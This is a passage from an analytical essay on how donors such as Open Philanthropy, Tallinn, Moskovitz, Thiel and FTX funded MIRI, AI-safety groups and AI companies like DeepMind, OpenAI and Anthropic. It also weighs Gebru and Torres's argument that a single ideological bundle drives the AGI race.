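Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the anonymous investors are shared funders. They may support life extension and effective altruism, as Buterin does, or they may have given to nothing else in these movements. The largest donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the 2021 gift a year through 2024. This condition is the best evidence of the donor's wishes, and it suggests that the donor wanted MIRI to last, but it doesn't show why. Any account of shared funders that relies on named donors therefore leaves out one of MIRI's two largest sources of money.

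### Open Philanthropy's doubts

Open Philanthropy published unusually frank reasons for its grants. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had explained in 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund, led the investigation. MIRI chose five of its recent results for review, most of them on how an ideal reasoner should handle mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy sent the results to its technical advisers and to eight outside academics. The advisers included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, and the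 team then met for a full day to discuss it.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its main research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it could fund. It compared the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the work was good. Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk.

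Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but settled on $500,000 for one year to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it. It made the grant partly because it thought its assessment might be wrong, wanted more researchers with different approaches, and credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values before almost anyone else was working on it. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time it had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also described MIRI as "particularly well-aligned with our values", especially on effective altruism, which is direct evidence that a shared outlook was one of many reasons MIRI got the money.

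In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical overall, but now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

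A funder can reasonably support work that it expects to fail. Suppose it thinks MIRI's research has a 90 percent chance of being worthless and a 10 percent chance of being worth 20 times as much as an ordinary grant. The expected value is 0.1 × 20 = 2 times that of an ordinary grant. The argument depends heavily on the guess of 20, which is hard to check.

Open Philanthropy explained its later grants much more briefly. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, on a grant that eventually reached $2.65 million, states that Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy gave almost the same explanation for $7.7 million in 2020. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which set both amounts, also decided on grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000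 Hours. Annual support for MIRI had grown about ninefold in four years, while the published case for it had changed little since 2017. MIRI's place in the effective altruism community may have mattered more than the research reviews suggest.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have used its money to steer MIRI's research. In 2016 it hoped MIRI's new machine learning work would be more promising than its mathematical work. In July 2017 MIRI announced that it would put relatively little effort into the machine learning work, partly because two researchers had left. Open Philanthropy still approved its much larger grant that October.

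### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that his former funder Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had expected advanced AI too late and had put the risk of disaster too low. He accused Open Philanthropy of letting these beliefs control its grants, and said that they had both publicly promoted the beliefs at the expense of "saner" ones.

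Yudkowsky's main examples were two reports by Open Philanthropy researchers. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra put the median date for human-level AI about 30 years away, and Joe Carlsmith later estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him that views like these would determine MIRI's chances of funding. He asked readers for evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy who expected AI sooner, and thought it more dangerous, had held real power over large sums before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. He said that merely allowing staff to disagree would not count.

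One commenter replied that people close to Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Another had collected eight forecasts at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, including their own, with a median of 2034. These forecasts are good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford effective altruists, but they don't show who controlled Open Philanthropy's money.

Luke Muehlhauser's career is more relevant, since he led MIRI from 2011 to 2015 and then joined Open Philanthropy. In *lukeprog’s quick takes*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view and that his own view had been close to MIRI's since 2010. Meeting Yudkowsky's test, though, would also require showing that he or a like-minded colleague could direct substantial grants based on that view.

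Yudkowsky has a strong case about the forecasts. AI has progressed far faster than Cotra's median implied, and an organization that publishes such estimates while dominating a field's funding can influence what others consider reasonable. His claim about funding is harder to reconcile with the $15.9 million that MIRI received. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, the year of Cotra's report.

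Long timelines may even have helped MIRI at first. The advisers in 2016 agreed that its mathematical research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. A funder that expected this would have had less reason to pay for that research and might have had more reason to pay for a campaign to halt AI development. But MIRI did not make such a campaign its main work until after Open Philanthropy's last large grant. The forecasts could therefore have led Open Philanthropy to support the wrong activities without reducing its total support for MIRI.

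### What donors and MIRI had to agree on

Open Philanthropy paid much of MIRI's budget even though it rejected MIRI's research plans. Both thought that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and that few people were working to prevent one. Open Philanthropy gave no transhumanist reason for its grants. It could support MIRI partly because there were few other groups to fund, though there were more as the field grew.

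Thiel's gifts show that donors could agree with MIRI even less, since he wanted AI sooner and MIRI wanted it to be safe. Many of MIRI's smaller donors gave both before and after it turned from research to campaigning, so they seem to have been loyal to the organization or its staff rather than to a particular strategy. But MIRI reported only how many donors returned, not how many earlier supporters didn't.

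Moskovitz's 2026 gift is harder to explain, because few organizations are closer than MIRI to the rationalist community, whose norms he had criticized on the EA Forum. The announcement of the $10 million gift does not include his reasons, but he may have come to share MIRI's view of what should happen next. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 statement to the New York Times in which Moskovitz said that AI was moving too fast and that the leading companies "should slow down and stop racing". This is a milder demand than MIRI's call for an international halt, and he made it months after the gift.

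## The same donors as investors in AI companies

Moskovitz gave $10 million in 2026 to MIRI's campaign against the race to superintelligence. In 2021 he had helped to start Anthropic, one of the companies in that race, by buying shares in it with Tuna. Tallinn led the same funding round, and Bankman-Fried's FTX invested far more a few months later. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk had earlier bought shares in DeepMind, and Musk and Open Philanthropy donated to OpenAI while it was a nonprofit. Critics say that the same people finance the race and the warnings about it. Several of the investors say they wanted to influence how the companies behaved.

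### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI, a goal few investors then took seriously. Hassabis and Legg looked for an investor at the August 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference Thiel had helped MIRI start. Both spoke there and went to a party at Thiel's house. By Hassabis's account, he expected the other guests to pitch their companies, so he talked to Thiel about chess instead, and Thiel invited him to pitch later. Thiel reportedly supplied about £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. He wanted AI to arrive soon, so he had a reason to invest even without a concern for safety.

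Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* describes Tallinn as an early backer and board member of DeepMind, and reports that he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups by 2023. He said of this strategy, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." Musk reportedly invested $5 million in DeepMind after meeting Hassabis in 2012. He said two years later that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a return.

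In January 2014, less than four years after DeepMind was founded, Google bought it for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Musk did not want Google to control the technology and tried unsuccessfully to arrange a rival bid. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an AI ethics board, but it never publicly named the board's members. The three investors made money from the sale but lost any influence their shares had given them over the company.

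### OpenAI

Musk's worry about Google was one reason he helped found OpenAI in December 2015. The announcement listed Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and several other people and companies as backers who had committed a total of $1 billion. OpenAI later said that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which together is roughly 14 percent of the $1 billion. The $90 million presumably includes money from Open Philanthropy, which was not a founding backer, so the founding backers gave an even smaller percentage of what they had committed.

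OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which has no shares to sell, so any money Thiel gave it at that stage was a gift, though *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* calls him a founding investor. Tallinn offered to support OpenAI's safety research and met its staff regularly but, according to Semafor, never put money in.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, sixty times its first grant to MIRI the year before. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, through which it hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the work the money would fund.

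The seat gave Open Philanthropy access, but its effect is hard to see from outside. While Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not keep him out against the opposition of employees and investors with billions of dollars at stake.

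Both large donors became estranged from OpenAI. Musk left the board in 2018 after a dispute over control and sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Moskovitz fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine reproduces. Neither received shares for his gifts. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent kept a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion.

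### Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on its first grant to MIRI, left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with six colleagues. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei turned to Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors, but Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard of the plan. Anthropic said Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Anthropic also lists as investors Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a longtermist funder now called Polaris Ventures. How much each of them invested is not known.

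Tallinn had doubts from the start. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety but called its creation "proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He did not take a board seat, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted a director who shared his worries. Muehlhauser served until 2024.

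By spring 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had not signed FLI's pause letter. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious laboratory and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, over safety concerns. But he was not sure that anyone should be building such models.

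He has nevertheless defended his general policy of investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders would have raised the money from venture capitalists anyway and that he can give more when he is richer. His gifts also matter most if AI advances quickly, which is when the shares are likely to rise. He accepts that people can fairly criticize someone who fears AI for investing in it, and says the risk of seeming to endorse Anthropic made him hesitate.

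Moskovitz told the New York Times in November 2026, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He had served as a board observer, who may attend meetings but not vote.

The second round was much larger, at $580 million. FTX supplied $500 million of that in late 2021 for about 13.5 percent of the company. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of the FTX Foundation's other donors, also took part, as did Tallinn. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), Bankman-Fried's interest came partly from his connection to Amodei, who shared his concern about powerful AI. FTX paid nearly four times as much for its shares as the Future Fund had awarded in total by mid-2022. It was the largest investor in the round, but its shares carried no vote, so it had the least formal influence relative to the amount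 it invested.

FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers. The two sales raised about $1.336 billion, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), or about ten times the Future Fund's awards. The buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, a vehicle linked to the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, and the Ford Foundation. Grigera Naón says Jane Street paid the entire $1.34 billion and now has a stake worth $35 billion, but both figures match FTX's whole holding, so Jane Street must own only part of it.

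EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* gives a much higher estimate of what the estate gave up, $117.6 billion. It multiplies the 7.84 percent of Anthropic that FTX still owned in 2024 by a company value of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic has issued many new shares since then, which reduces the percentage that older shares represent. If the same holding were worth $35 billion, it would be only about 2.3 percent of the company at that valuation.

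### What became of the stakes

| Company | Donor | Date | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Peter Thiel | 2010–11 | About £1.4 million | Google bought the company in 2014 |
| DeepMind | Jaan Tallinn | Before 2014 | Not known | Google bought the company in 2014 |
| DeepMind | Elon Musk | About 2012 | About $5 million | Google bought the company in 2014 |
| OpenAI | Elon Musk | From 2015 | Under $45 million | A gift, so no shares |
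| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | 2017 | $30 million | A gift, with a board seat until 2021 |
| Anthropic | Jaan Tallinn | 2021–22 | Part of two rounds | Made him a billionaire |
| Anthropic | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 2021 | Part of the first round | Moved to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
| Anthropic | FTX | 2021 | $500 million | Estate sold it for $1.34 billion |

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* values the company at about $1.5 trillion at that price and reports that the shares traded above $110 on December 1. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a value of $1.1 trillion at a slightly higher share price, probably because it excludes shares that staff have the right to receive later. Private investors had valued the company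 at $965 billion in May (Ruwitch, 2026). OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March and has more recently sought a private valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Moskovitz and Tuna's stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman said they had moved it to a nonprofit so they would not profit personally. He declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still holds the shares or whether it funds AI safety.

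### Was a seat inside worth having?

The critics' best evidence is the order in which the companies appeared. Musk backed DeepMind to monitor it, then helped found OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it gave too little attention to safety, and Tallinn and Moskovitz helped them start Anthropic. Each time, donors who feared a race funded a new competitor. All three companies are now at or near the front of the field. Tallinn himself had identified this danger when he described the creation of Anthropic as proliferation.

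It is less clear how much the donors' money contributed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, so the first round was less than 0.1% of the total. Early money can matter more than its size suggests, because a new company has fewer other sources of funding. But venture capitalists funded other companies started by former OpenAI staff, and Tallinn is probably right that they would have funded Anthropic too.

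That defense weakens the other one, because if Amodei could easily have replaced Tallinn's money, he had little need to listen to Tallinn. The two claims are consistent only if the founders preferred investors who would not press them for profit. Even then, the benefit was freedom for the founders, and the investors gained no control over how the founders used it.

Anthropic is now controlled mostly by people other than these donors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the seven founders jointly own a single share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven board members. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, appoints the other four, and its trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants for Tallinn's fund, thinks that the trust looks like a body for good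 corporate governance rather than AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

He also found that Anthropic's filing for the share sale mentions existential risk only briefly. By his reading, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, which is close to what Tallinn fears most, and the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. An investor who bought shares to prevent a race has not prevented one. The investment may still have produced a somewhat more careful competitor than would otherwise have existed, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

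Owning shares has at least not stopped Moskovitz and Tallinn from criticizing AI development in public. Moskovitz criticized Anthropic's speed on the day of its listing. About two weeks later, Tallinn told the BBC that AI training should pause, saying "that process needs to stop" (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). A halt would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money, so these statements are better evidence of sincerity than Musk's signature on the 2023 pause letter, which he signed while starting a competitor.

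### How a stake can pay for criticism

Suppose a donor buys $10 million of shares in an AI company and they rise a hundredfold, to $1 billion. The donor gives them to a foundation that grants 5 percent of its assets each year, or $50 million, to groups that test the company's models, criticize its conduct and lobby for rules to slow it down. If the shares then double in value, the groups' funding also doubles, to $100 million a year.

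Suppose one of these groups publishes a damaging report, a government delays the company's next model, and the shares fall by 30 percent. The foundation loses $300 million, or six years of grants at the old rate, and the groups' yearly income drops to $35 million. The groups therefore have a financial interest in the share price, even though the donor no longer has a personal one. If the foundation had sold the shares at once and bought something unrelated to AI, it could have kept paying $50 million a year whatever the report found.

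The same example can also illustrate Tallinn's defense. If there was a 90 percent chance that another investor would have supplied the $10 million, the donor's purchase added only $1 million to the company's expected funding, and in return the critics gained $50 million a year. This calculation leaves out any effect the donor's reputation had in attracting staff and later investors. Researchers who worried about AI may have been more willing to join a company that Tallinn had backed.

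The example also doesn't support the strongest version of the critics' charge, that the warnings are a form of advertising. A donor who wanted to help the company would be unlikely to pay people to campaign for stopping it. The milder, more realistic danger is that a group that knows where its money comes from may investigate a different company, or word its findings more gently, without anyone asking it to.

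### Giving by Anthropic's founders and staff

People at Anthropic have promised far more than the early investors have given. The seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

The pledge is a percentage, so its value moves with the market. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price, only a month before the listing. The company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, enough to start giving on a large scale. The first announced gift is an odd fit for these movements. The US Treasury secretary said that at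 least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children.

Anthropic has also promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026) reports that the fund will consider large donations to ordinary nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, and may spend some of the money on AI's effects on employment.

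Donations from Anthropic's staff are harder to predict because it has about 5,300 employees. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) values their options and other share awards at over $270 billion at the first day's closing price. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. When staff donate shares, Anthropic adds nonvoting shares of its own. It also works with companies that run donor-advised funds, so outsiders may never learn which groups received the money.

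Observers expect much of this money to reach effective altruist causes. Amodei once pledged part of his income through Giving What We Can, an organization tied to the movement, though he now says he is not an effective altruist. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees. Good Ventures reportedly stopped funding that field in 2024, so the new donors could support causes that Moskovitz dropped and make the movement less dependent on him. Many of its organizations could also come to rely on a single company's share price.

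Donations from Anthropic employees are more awkward for groups that assess AI companies than money from Tallinn or Moskovitz. An employee who donates to a testing group may be building the model that the group is testing, and Anthropic would match the gift with its own shares.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

The grantmakers' rules deal with parts of this problem. SFF's rule covers its evaluators, but Tallinn, much of whose fortune now comes from Anthropic, can still adjust the results. FLI refuses money from AI companies, but this would not clearly rule out a gift from an Anthropic employee. Coefficient Giving's promise to pass on shares to the Against Malaria Foundation does not cover the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to the unnamed nonprofit.

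Conflicts of interest from personal ties are at least as hard to manage as those from shareholdings. When Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and also advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic and is now its president. Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. The disclosure let readers discount Open Philanthropy's judgment, but it did not transfer the grant decision to someone more independent.

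## Whether shared funding shows a single project

Several of Anthropic's first investors had already put money into MIRI, DeepMind or OpenAI, and some now pay for campaigns to slow AI down. Gebru and Torres attribute this pattern to one movement. In their 2024 First Monday paper on the TESCREAL bundle, they argue that a family of seven ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shared funding is part of their evidence, but most of their case does not depend on it.

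### The argument from money

According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, on reporting about projects and the financial connections between organizations, and on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources support three separate arguments.

The historical argument is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized transhumanism in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, and that the other ideologies grew out of transhumanism or alongside it. The argument from belief is that adherents of all seven ideologies look forward to a technological paradise, and that AGI is supposed to bring either that paradise or human extinction. Both arguments could be sound even if no donor had funded more than one of the movements.

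The argument from money runs roughly as follows:

1. A handful of current and former billionaires hold TESCREAL views or share their vision of the future.
2. They have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.
3. Much of this money has supported attempts to build AGI.
4. They gave it because of those views.
5. Therefore, TESCREAL ideologies drive the AGI race.

The fourth step is implicit, but the argument needs it because people can fund AGI for other reasons. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but holds that the ideologies are an equally important part of the explanation. Establishing this step requires separate evidence of what the donors believe, because citing the payments as proof of the belief would be circular.

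Torres's Truthdig article first describes a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The looser definition makes it too easy to classify a donor as a TESCREAList. Someone who supported both an effective altruist charity and MIRI could count, whatever they thought about posthumans or space.

### Checking the tens of billions

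The sums in the seven cases do not reach tens of billions of dollars unless one counts what company shares were worth years later.

| What one counts | Approximate total |
|---|---|
| The donors' gifts to AI safety, biosecurity, longtermist, rationalist and life-extension groups, through 2023 | $1.2 billion |
| The same kinds of gifts through 2026 | $3 billion |
| The same, plus everything else Coefficient Giving has directed, including malaria nets | $9 billion |
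| The price all investors paid for shares in Anthropic's first two rounds | $0.7 billion |
| The later value of the Anthropic shares that FTX bought | $35 billion |

The $3 billion includes everything Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026, the roughly $500 million that FLI raised from Buterin's coins, SFF's rounds, the Future Fund's awards, Musk's gifts to FLI and OpenAI, and Thiel's much smaller gifts. It excludes Coefficient Giving's support for effective altruist groups and its biosecurity grants before 2024, for which there are no separate totals. The $9 billion row includes them, along with large sums for aid to poor people and for chicken welfare.

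The 2023 total is the fairest comparison with a paper from early 2024, and is less than a tenth of the lowest figure that "tens of billions" could mean. Gebru and Torres's list of billionaires also includes Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, whose gifts are not in the table. Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which works on longevity. The Truthdig article calls this a donation, but it was presumably an investment, since Retro is a company.

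Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, mixes the two kinds of money. The five sums in its list of "where the money went" total about $1.54 billion. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion of that in 2015, most of which never arrived, and FTX spent $500 million on Anthropic shares. Only about $37 million, or 2.4 percent of the total, consists of completed gifts from Thiel to MIRI and from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety.

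Gebru and Torres may have meant money that donors had pledged to give over their lifetimes, or they may have included spending by companies such as Microsoft, whose investment in OpenAI reportedly reached $10 billion in 2023. But pledged money has not yet funded anything, and Microsoft is not one of the billionaires on the list. Gifts could still reach the figure, because Anthropic's founders have pledged shares worth $112 billion, though nobody knows how much of that will go to these movements.

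A smaller total could still have a large effect, since $1 billion can dominate a field of small nonprofits, but it makes the argument about the AGI race harder to defend. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October 2026, nearly all of it from investors with no known tie to the bundle. The argument is strongest on timing, because Thiel, Tallinn and Musk funded DeepMind when few others would.

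### Shared premises and opposite demands

Critics of the bundle have mostly attacked the argument from belief. Brennan accepts part of that argument and compares Silicon Valley to American politics. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice that both wanted elections and free speech, and would learn something true from the term "liberal democracy". Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think that AI will greatly shape the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, whereas Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could have prevented.

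Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven ideas as if they held them all. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Gebru conceded something similar in the Truthdig discussion, saying that the later letters of the acronym do not have to involve transhumanism, although longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. She thought all seven shared the utilitarian habit of maximizing some quantity.

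Torres replies that people who fear AI and people who want to accelerate it imagine the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Torres considers these divisions "familial", even after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home.

Two people with the same values could fund opposing projects because they disagree about the risk of extinction. Suppose both value a good outcome from AGI at 100 and human extinction at −1,000. If one puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, building AGI has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so that person should fund a laboratory. If the other puts it at 50 percent, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450, so that person should fund a campaign to close the laboratory.

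The same calculation also weakens the case for a single project. A project needs people who want some of the same things done, and these two would fund opposing work. Gebru and Torres have good evidence that some leading figures share a worldview, but they need much more to show that this worldview determines what a donor funds.

Other critics have been harsher. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which is sympathetic to human enhancement, called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins philosophies with incompatible principles. That goes too far, because one can group people in an unflattering way without alleging a secret plan, and one reader of their essay pointed out that nearly all the labels fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Habryka made a better point when he said that he had never met a cosmist, even though the idea implies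 that he is great friends with them. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that the account was "highly polemical" and ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder, which does not address the complaint about history.

The bundling method can also be applied to almost anybody. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies it to the critics of TESCREAL, tracing their ideas to religious and political writing of the early and mid-20th century and giving them the acronym "R9PRESENTATIONALism". This doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, since both sides could form bundles, but it suggests that a common ancestry is easy to find and proves little about what people are doing now.

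*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the seven more neutrally, as "distinct but overlapping communities" whose ideas gave rise to AI alignment research. It adds that some AI ethics researchers think this origin undermines the legitimacy of the research. Even if they are right about the origin, whether a method for making AI systems obey instructions works does not depend on who first wanted it or paid for it.

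### The cases compared

Gifts and investments need separate rows. FLI's two large donors also need separate rows, because their gifts had little in common apart from the recipient.

| Case | Movements funded | Main sums | Stated reason | Who chose the grants | Share of giving | Later split | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Life extension, rationalist, AI safety | $1.6 million to MIRI, $3.5 million for aging research | Reviving technological progress | Thiel | MIRI under 2% of a year's giving | Yes, over slowing AI | Several interests, joined by a theory of stagnation |
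| Tallinn | All four | About $34 million in SFF's 2026 round | Keeping AI from displacing humanity | Mostly SFF's evaluators | Life extension 0.6% of his part of that round | None known with a charity | Advisers, within his own priority |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | All four | Most of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 | Doing the most good | Mostly staff | AI about 35% in 2025 | With rationalists in 2024, partly reversed | Several interests under one principle |
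| FTX Future Fund | EA and longtermism, AI safety, rationalist | $132 million by mid-2022 | Improving the long-term future | Staff, regrantors and an open call | Not known for Bankman-Fried | No, FTX collapsed | Single ideology |
| Musk and FLI | AI safety, with some money reaching EA and rationalist groups | $10 million pledged, $4 million later | Researchers' concern about AI | FLI's reviewers | Small next to his X Prize gifts | FLI refuses his company's money | Several interests |
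| Buterin and FLI | All four | About $500 million raised by FLI | Reducing existential risks | Buterin chose FLI, which chose its grantees | Possibly under half | He now criticizes its politics | Several interests, some with a common reason |
| MIRI's donors | Varies by donor | $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $20 million from anonymous investors | From building AI safely to halting it | Donors, committees and SFF | Small for Thiel and Coefficient Giving | Thiel left | Small field |
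| Investors in AI companies | None, since these are companies | $704 million in Anthropic's first two rounds, from all investors | Influence over safety | The investors | Not a gift | Musk sued OpenAI | Small field, plus expected returns |

Only the Future Fund fits the single-ideology explanation well, and its ideology was longtermism. Thiel's theory of stagnation is arguably also an ideology, but not the one that Gebru and Torres describe.

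The influence of Tallinn's advisers explains his few transhumanist grants much better than it explains the rest, because his AI safety grants match what he says in interviews. His advisers work toward a goal he set.

Moskovitz and Tuna come closest to applying a single principle to all their giving, but it leads them to fund mosquito nets as well as AI research. In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru said that billionaires like this outlook because it flatters them. On her account, it lets them believe they should save humanity with their intellect and money, without having to give up their wealth now for people they exploit. This could help explain Musk's praise for longtermism. It fits Moskovitz and Tuna badly, since effective altruists urge the rich to give their money away and the two have pledged $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations.

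Buterin is the hardest donor to classify. He comes closest to the TESCREAL description of any donor in the table, because he chose to fund all four movements himself. But much of his money went to pandemic relief and malaria prevention, and he did not intend his gift to FLI to be so large.

The MIRI row supports the small-field explanation because its donors wanted different things from the same institute. *Jaan Tallinn*, an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a remark that alignment had plenty of cash, and that if a really good charity appeared, Open Philanthropy, Founders Fund, Musk and Tallinn would "all fight each other to throw money at it". The remark was a joke, but it describes how rich donors with too few places to give can end up on the same donor list without any plan.

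Across all the cases, the donors' known gifts for life extension and human enhancement come to roughly $15 million, or about half a percent of the $3 billion, even counting all of SFF's recent money for the Foresight Institute. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle, yet it received almost none of the philanthropy. These figures could understate support for transhumanism, because money for its aims may go mainly to companies, as Altman's $180 million did. Gebru and Torres would also say that AGI is itself the main transhumanist project, so a gift to make AGI safe already counts. That argument again relies on the donor's beliefs, because a donor can also want safe AI simply to avoid being killed by it.

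### Why counting links misleads

Diagrams of the bundle usually link two organizations if they share a donor. A funder with *n* recipients creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so 10 recipients produce 45 links and 100 produce 4,950. If the 115 entries in SFF's 2026 main round all went to different groups, that round alone created 6,555 links, including one between a campaign to halt AI and a conservative institute on family life.

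The number of links between charities that share a funder grows much faster than the money. A funder that splits the same budget among twice as many charities creates about four times as many links, although each charity then depends on it less. Mergers also add links. If two funders each support 50 charities, with none in common, they create 2,450 links in total. If they merge without changing any grants, the total rises to 4,950.

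Suppose a broad funder provides 1 percent of the budget of each of 90 global health charities and 50 percent of the budget of each of 10 AI safety groups. To reflect this difference in shares, one can weight each pair of organizations by multiplying their two shares. A pair of AI groups then gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a health charity and an AI group get 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

| Kind of pair | Number of links | Share of links | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of weight |
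|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two health charities | 4,005 | 81% | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 2% |
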